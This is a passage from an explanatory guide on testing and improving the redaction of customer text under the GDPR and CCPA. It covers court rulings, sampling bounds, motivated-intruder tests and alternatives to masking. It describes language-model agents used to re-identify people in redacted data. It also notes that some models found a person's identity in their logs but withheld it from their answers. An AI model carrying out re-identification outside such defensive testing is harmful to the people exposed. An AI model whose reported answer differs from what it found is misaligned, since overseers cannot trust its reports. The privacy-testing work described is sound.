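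Both judges weighed relevance against privacy under the federal rules on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Neither applied the CCPA, which would not have blocked disclosure anyway because it lets businesses comply with court orders. The judges called the conversations "de-identified", but they might not meet California's definition of deidentified information. The protective order partly served the purpose of the contract that California's definition requires, but a judge can punish anyone who violates the order.

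Critics thought the judges had too much faith in redaction. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objected after the first order that nobody had asked or notified the users. It pointed to a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 English-language conversations, in which reporters read a random sample of 500. One conversation contained a draft complaint to the police so detailed, including the names of the user's children, that removing the account information would not have hidden who wrote it.

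That example is strong evidence against removing only account details, but weaker evidence against OpenAI's process, which also tried to mask names in the text. The objection about notice is harder to answer, because the users had no lawyer in the case and had to rely on OpenAI, whose commercial interest in withholding the conversations happened to match their interest in privacy.

### Too much redaction

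On January 15, ten days after Stein's decision, Judge Wang said that OpenAI had over-redacted the conversations in a way that was "frankly mindboggling" and ordered it to quickly redo the work and redact less, according to Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. A tool that masks every name and web address would also remove reporters' bylines and links to articles, which plaintiffs in a copyright case need to find.

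In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). That is more than four times as many as in the earlier sample, whose size had helped to justify the first order.

The news organisations asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI "chose obstruction" over releasing datasets and logs (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). They say that an OpenAI engineer's testimony contradicted the company's earlier claims. They also allege that OpenAI had built a collection of about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit and used it internally to look for copied text (Сизов's *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (2026)).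 If that is true, it weakens OpenAI's argument that preparing such data was a heavy burden, but not its argument about users' privacy. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion. In early November the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the main copyright claims need a trial (Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026)).

The parcel company could face a smaller version of this dispute. A retailer suing it over missing goods might ask for every complaint about lost parcels, and a judge could treat the company's redaction as a reason to allow the request. If the tool had masked the names of shops and depots, the company might have to redact the original messages again. It must also keep those originals once it expects a lawsuit, even if it had planned to delete them to make the redacted copies anonymous.

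## How can an organisation show that its redaction is good enough?

An organisation can show that it took reasonable care by measuring what its redaction tool misses in its own text, fixing the problems it finds and limiting who can see the redacted text. To show that the text is anonymous or deidentified, it also needs evidence that nobody with realistic means could identify the writers from it.

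Evidence that an organisation took reasonable care is useful even when it does not show that the redacted text falls outside the GDPR and the CCPA, because both laws then still require the organisation to protect the text.

### Testing the tool on the company's own tickets

The parcel company should start with a random sample of the tickets it wants to redact, including misspelt messages and long email threads. Two reviewers independently mark every personal detail in the originals and then settle their disagreements. The company runs the tool on the same tickets, with the settings it plans to use, and compares the output with the reviewers' marks. If it changes the settings to fix the misses, it needs a fresh sample to test them, because the new settings will suit the first sample better than the rest of the archive.

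Published tests found large differences between languages and between types of detail, so the company should calculate recall separately for each. It should also count the tickets with at least one missed detail and the customers who wrote them. If one ticket in 1,000 has a missed detail and the errors are independent, a customer who wrote 40 tickets has about a 4% chance of having at least one such ticket.

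The reviewers should also judge whether a stranger, a neighbour or an employee could work out who wrote each redacted ticket. Marta's masked ticket would pass if they counted only missed direct identifiers, because it contains no missed names or numbers.

Neither law sets a minimum recall. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) estimated one for search data that Alphabet, Google's parent company, must share with rival search engines under EU competition law. They assumed that a missed name would identify someone and that a 5% chance of identification was acceptable, which gives a minimum recall of 95%. They would accept 88% if contracts and security controls discourage recipients from trying to identify anyone. Allowing for errors in the data and in verifying matches raises the figure to 97.6%.

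A recall of 88% leaves 12 of every 100 names unredacted. That might count as reasonable care if only a few analysts use the text in a locked system, but it is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's draft, which requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every person.

### The rule of three

Suppose the reviewers check 3,000 redacted tickets and find no misses. Some of the tickets they did not check may still be faulty. If the true share of faulty tickets is *p*, the probability of drawing 3,000 clean ones is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. When *p* is 0.1%, this probability is about 5%, and it is smaller for any larger *p*. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of its tickets are faulty.

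If a check of *n* randomly chosen documents finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the share of documents with a miss is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is known as the rule of three. A sample of 3,000 tickets without a miss therefore gives a bound of about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 faulty tickets in an archive of a million. Lowering that to 100 would take a sample of 30,000 tickets without a miss.

A single faulty ticket among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. If only 150 of the tickets are in Ukrainian and all of those are clean, the bound for Ukrainian is 2%, so the company should sample each important language separately. The bound also rises if reviewers miss some faulty tickets. If they would notice only 90% of them, finding none in a sample of 3,000 gives a bound of 0.11%.

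Sampling is a poor way to prove that a file contains no faulty tickets. If one of 10,000 tickets identifies its writer, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 30% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of finding it, reviewers would have to read 9,500. A clean sample is therefore good evidence of reasonable care, but cannot establish that a whole dataset is anonymous under the EDPB's draft.

### The motivated intruder test

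The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to test supposedly anonymous data by considering what a "motivated intruder" could do. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people who might know more. For valuable data, the organisation should also consider intruders with specialist skills or a willingness to break the law.

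The ICO's guidance, which is under review, does not bind authorities in the EU or California. But UK law, like the GDPR, refers to means "reasonably likely to be used", so the test suits the GDPR well. In California, the test's results would help a company show that nobody can reasonably link the text to a consumer.

For the parcel company, likely intruders include a journalist, an estranged partner and a curious neighbour. The company can run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may know about sources its employees would overlook. A lucky guess does not count as a success, because the intruder needs some certainty about who the person is.

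d'Entremont and colleagues describe how much work such tests used to take. In one for the UK's Office for National Statistics, researchers spent an estimated 360 to 400 hours looking for 100 people in two surveys. In one of the surveys, they correctly matched six of 50 people using open sources and 12 after buying commercial data.

A test that relies only on public sources can miss identifications that people could make from personal knowledge. When the same office asked its staff to find people in results from the 2021 census, they claimed 81 identifications, of which 40 were correct. Of the 81 claims, 59 concerned family and friends. The parcel company could ask help-desk employees whether they recognise any customers in the redacted tickets.

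### Testing with AI agents

The ICO lists AI chatbots among the tools an intruder might use. A small team using AI agents that search the web can try to identify far more people than before, as the test of Google's search data shows.

In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Alphabet must anonymise the search data. It must delete searches containing any name or similar term that 50 or fewer signed-in users had searched for, and can keep at most three related searches together. Six researchers used language models to help them build profiles of 98,501 people, many of them from event programmes, and look for searches these people might have made. For example, a conference speaker might log in to her university's website from another city.

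The team proposed 1,972 matches. Alphabet checked them against its account records, confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could neither confirm nor reject 761. The confirmed matches were 0.094% of the people targeted. The test took 283 hours, or about three hours and €105 of labour per confirmed match.

The researchers had set 0.47% as the threshold for an insignificant risk, so they concluded that the data passed. In setting that threshold, they assumed that contracts, audits and separate computer systems would deter most attacks. The threshold also applies to the average risk, and the researchers acknowledge that some people may be at higher risk. If every unsettled match were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, which is above the threshold. The team also did not contact anyone or look for people they knew.

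However, only 5.7% of the proposed matches that Alphabet could at least partly check were correct. An attacker without Alphabet's records would have had little way to tell which matches were right, so many of the 93 may resemble the lucky guesses that neither the EDPB nor the ICO counts as identification. A company that runs such a test should therefore report both how many people the agent found and how many of its answers were wrong. It should also set its threshold before seeing the results.

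The parcel company knows who wrote each ticket, so it can score an agent's answers automatically. If each attempt costs less than $0.50, as in earlier experiments, attacking all 10,000 tickets would cost under $5,000. The company could then test every ticket instead of a sample, at least against attacks that use public sources.

An organisation should test its redaction by trying to re-identify people with more than one model. When Li and colleagues attacked 53 real interviews that Presidio had masked, GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. A company that tested with GPT-5.1 alone would have missed at least 14 identifiable people. Repeating each attack also helps, because a model's results can vary between runs. In a small check on 17 interviews, Gemini 3 Flash gave a different outcome for two of them when the researchers ran it again on the same day.

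The company should search the agents' logs for customers' names too, because a model can find the right person but refuse to name them in its answer. Some models that Wen and Li tested did this in up to 62% of transcripts. The logs also show which phrases led the agent to a customer, so reviewers know what to change.

The test itself can expose personal data, because the agent's queries reach a search engine even if the model runs on the company's own computers.

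### What protects better than masking?

Li and colleagues compared several alternatives to masking on the same 53 interviews, all chosen because they were vulnerable to such attacks. They used three models with web search to attack each version. To measure how useful the text remained, they counted how many of 4,758 pairs of facts someone could still recover from it. Each pair combined a fact about the interviewee, such as a job in health research, with something the interviewee said about using AI.

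| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Older method with a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
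| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

**Rewriting against a simulated attacker.** In AURA, the researchers' own method, an agent first attacks the original text and reports which details helped the attack. A language model then rewrites the text over several rounds, until a simulated attacker can no longer infer those details. AURA generates several replacements for the passages that changed, picks the version that reveals least, and leaves the rest of the text alone. In Marta's ticket, it might change "I teach cello at the only music school in Brisk Harbour" to "I work in education".

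Most of AURA's protection seems to come from choosing the right details. When it looked only for eight standard attributes, such as age, location and occupation, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 people, about as many as with the older method. When it also looked for the details that made each interview recognisable, they identified between 0 and 7. For help-desk messages, the parcel company should tell its tool to look for news events and unusual workplaces as well as names.

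Some versions of AURA left nobody identifiable to Gemini 3 Flash. With only 53 interviews, the 95% interval for that result still reaches 6.7%. (The rule of three gives 5.7%, because it considers only the upper limit, while the researchers used a two-sided interval.)

Rewriting can also make a text inaccurate. Human raters found no false information in 87% of AURA's passages, compared with only half of the 16 passages they checked from the brief-instruction method. A company that studies complaints should compare some of the rewrites with the originals.

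**Surrogate substitution** keeps text natural and useful. Albanese and colleagues' local language models replaced 99% of the labelled details in customer-service conversations. The team then trained a small model on the altered text to predict each original conversation's sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average error was 0.029 when the better of the two local models had altered the text, compared with 0.417 when another method had deleted words instead.

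That study counted only eight types of detail, such as names, addresses and order numbers, and did not test whether anyone could identify the customers. The 99% is therefore evidence of careful redaction, but it doesn't show that the customers are anonymous. A missed name also looks like the invented ones around it, so the company has to compare the output with the originals to find misses. An agent can sometimes tell real names from invented ones by searching the web. For example, it would find no cello teacher called Elena Novak in Brisk Harbour, but it might well find Marta Keller.

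Organisations often **generalise** details, for instance by replacing a town with its region, to achieve *k*-anonymity, which requires each record to share its combination of details with at least *k* − 1 others. Deußer and colleagues describe a method for text that masks the riskiest terms until it reaches a chosen *k*. The parcel company could instead convert each complaint into a few fixed fields, such as region, month and type of goods, and release only combinations shared by at least 20 customers. This would keep unusual sentences out of the release. But if all 20 customers in a group had lost medicine, anyone who knew that Marta was in the group would learn that she had too.

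**Differentially private rewriting** replaces words partly at random, and a smaller ε makes the replacements more random. At ε = 10 the attackers identified nobody, but the text had lost every pair of facts. At ε = 140 the text was less useful than AURA's and generally less private. The mathematical guarantee is also weak at these settings, because the limit of *e*^ε, which here applies to each token, is already about 22,000 at ε = 10.

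Aggregation replaces individual messages with totals or averages. It usually protects people better than any rewriting of single messages, but analysts can no longer read what customers wrote or investigate a new problem.

**Human review** catches some of what software misses, but it is slow and reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers caught 90% of the misses left by a tool with 98% recall, overall recall would rise to 99.8%. The improvement would be smaller if reviewers and the tool overlooked the same unusual names. Reviewers' time is probably best spent on long messages and on those in which an agent came close to identifying someone.

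### Access, deletion, contracts and retesting

d'Entremont and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the probability that someone attacks the data by the probability that the attack succeeds. If a recipient has a 10% chance of trying to identify Marta and a 2% chance of succeeding, the risk to her is 0.2%. Better redaction makes an attack less likely to succeed, while controls on the data make one less likely to happen.

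**Restricted access** can count towards anonymity. Under the EDPB's draft, a company can normally assume that only authorised users will have access to a file with appropriate security. The company must still examine what those users could find out, because restrictions alone do not make data anonymous. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute with excellent security still assumes that its patient data might leak, and considers hackers and accidental recipients. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives because they are extremely unlikely to receive the leaked data.

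Deleting the originals also helps show that redaction is good enough, because it removes the easiest way to trace a redacted ticket back to a person. The ICO considers this essential when an organisation anonymises data for its own use. If the organisation keeps anything that would let it identify people, the redacted copy is only pseudonymised.

**Contracts** that ban re-identification only supplement technical measures under the GDPR, while California requires them for deidentification.

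Encryption, staff training and access logs mainly count towards security. Encryption protects a file from thieves, but an analyst with the key can still read about Marta's school. Logs discourage misuse and help the company investigate it, but they don't make the text less identifying.

The rules for Google's search data combine several of these controls. Recipients must keep the data in a separate system, may not link it with other data and must undergo regular independent audits. The Commission still accepts that the GDPR applies to the shared data, because the anonymisation protects the people who searched but not the people they searched for. The parcel company has the same problem when a customer names a neighbour or a courier.

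**Retesting** checks whether a claim of anonymity still holds. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years but refused in the fourth, when the programme had fewer participants and press coverage had made them easier to identify. The parcel company should retest when it changes its tool, adds a recipient or learns of a much stronger AI model. It should keep the results with its other records of the redaction.

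### One ticket prepared for three uses

If the parcel company wants to use Marta's complaint to find failing depots, help a university study complaints, and publish figures on its website, it should prepare a different version for each purpose.

| | Internal analytics | Research partner | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version** | "Customer reports a lost parcel. Brisk Harbour depot, 14 March." | "A customer complains that the company lost a parcel containing medicine." | "Customers reported 340 lost parcels containing medicine this year." |
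| **Main evidence** | Hand-checked random sample | Agent attacks on every ticket, plus human review | Checks for small or overlapping counts |
| **GDPR claim** | Personal data handled with reasonable care, possibly pseudonymised | Probably anonymous for the university, but not for the company | Probably anonymous for everyone |
| **CCPA claim** | Personal information kept reasonably secure | Deidentified, if the company and the university meet the conditions | Aggregate consumer information |

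For **internal analytics**, the depot and date are necessary, but they also make it easy for an employee to find Marta's original message, so the company should not call this version anonymous or deidentified. It can show reasonable care by leaving out the medicine, which analysts do not need to compare depots, and by keeping the originals where analysts cannot open them. This separation also supports a claim that the data is pseudonymised.

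The research partner, a university, needs to know what customers lost, but not when or where. The company removes the dates, shuffles the sentences and gives the university access through a secure system. If the agents and reviewers cannot identify anyone, the file is probably anonymous for the university, as long as the university works independently and cannot obtain the originals.

For **public release**, the company has to compare the count with its other published figures. If it reports 340 lost parcels containing medicine for the whole region and 339 for the region without Brisk Harbour, readers can work out that one customer in the town lost medicine. A neighbour might guess that it was Marta. The company could refuse to publish any count below 20, or any figures from which readers could get such a count by subtraction. It should be more cautious than with the university, because it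 can end the university's access but cannot recall a figure that strangers have copied.
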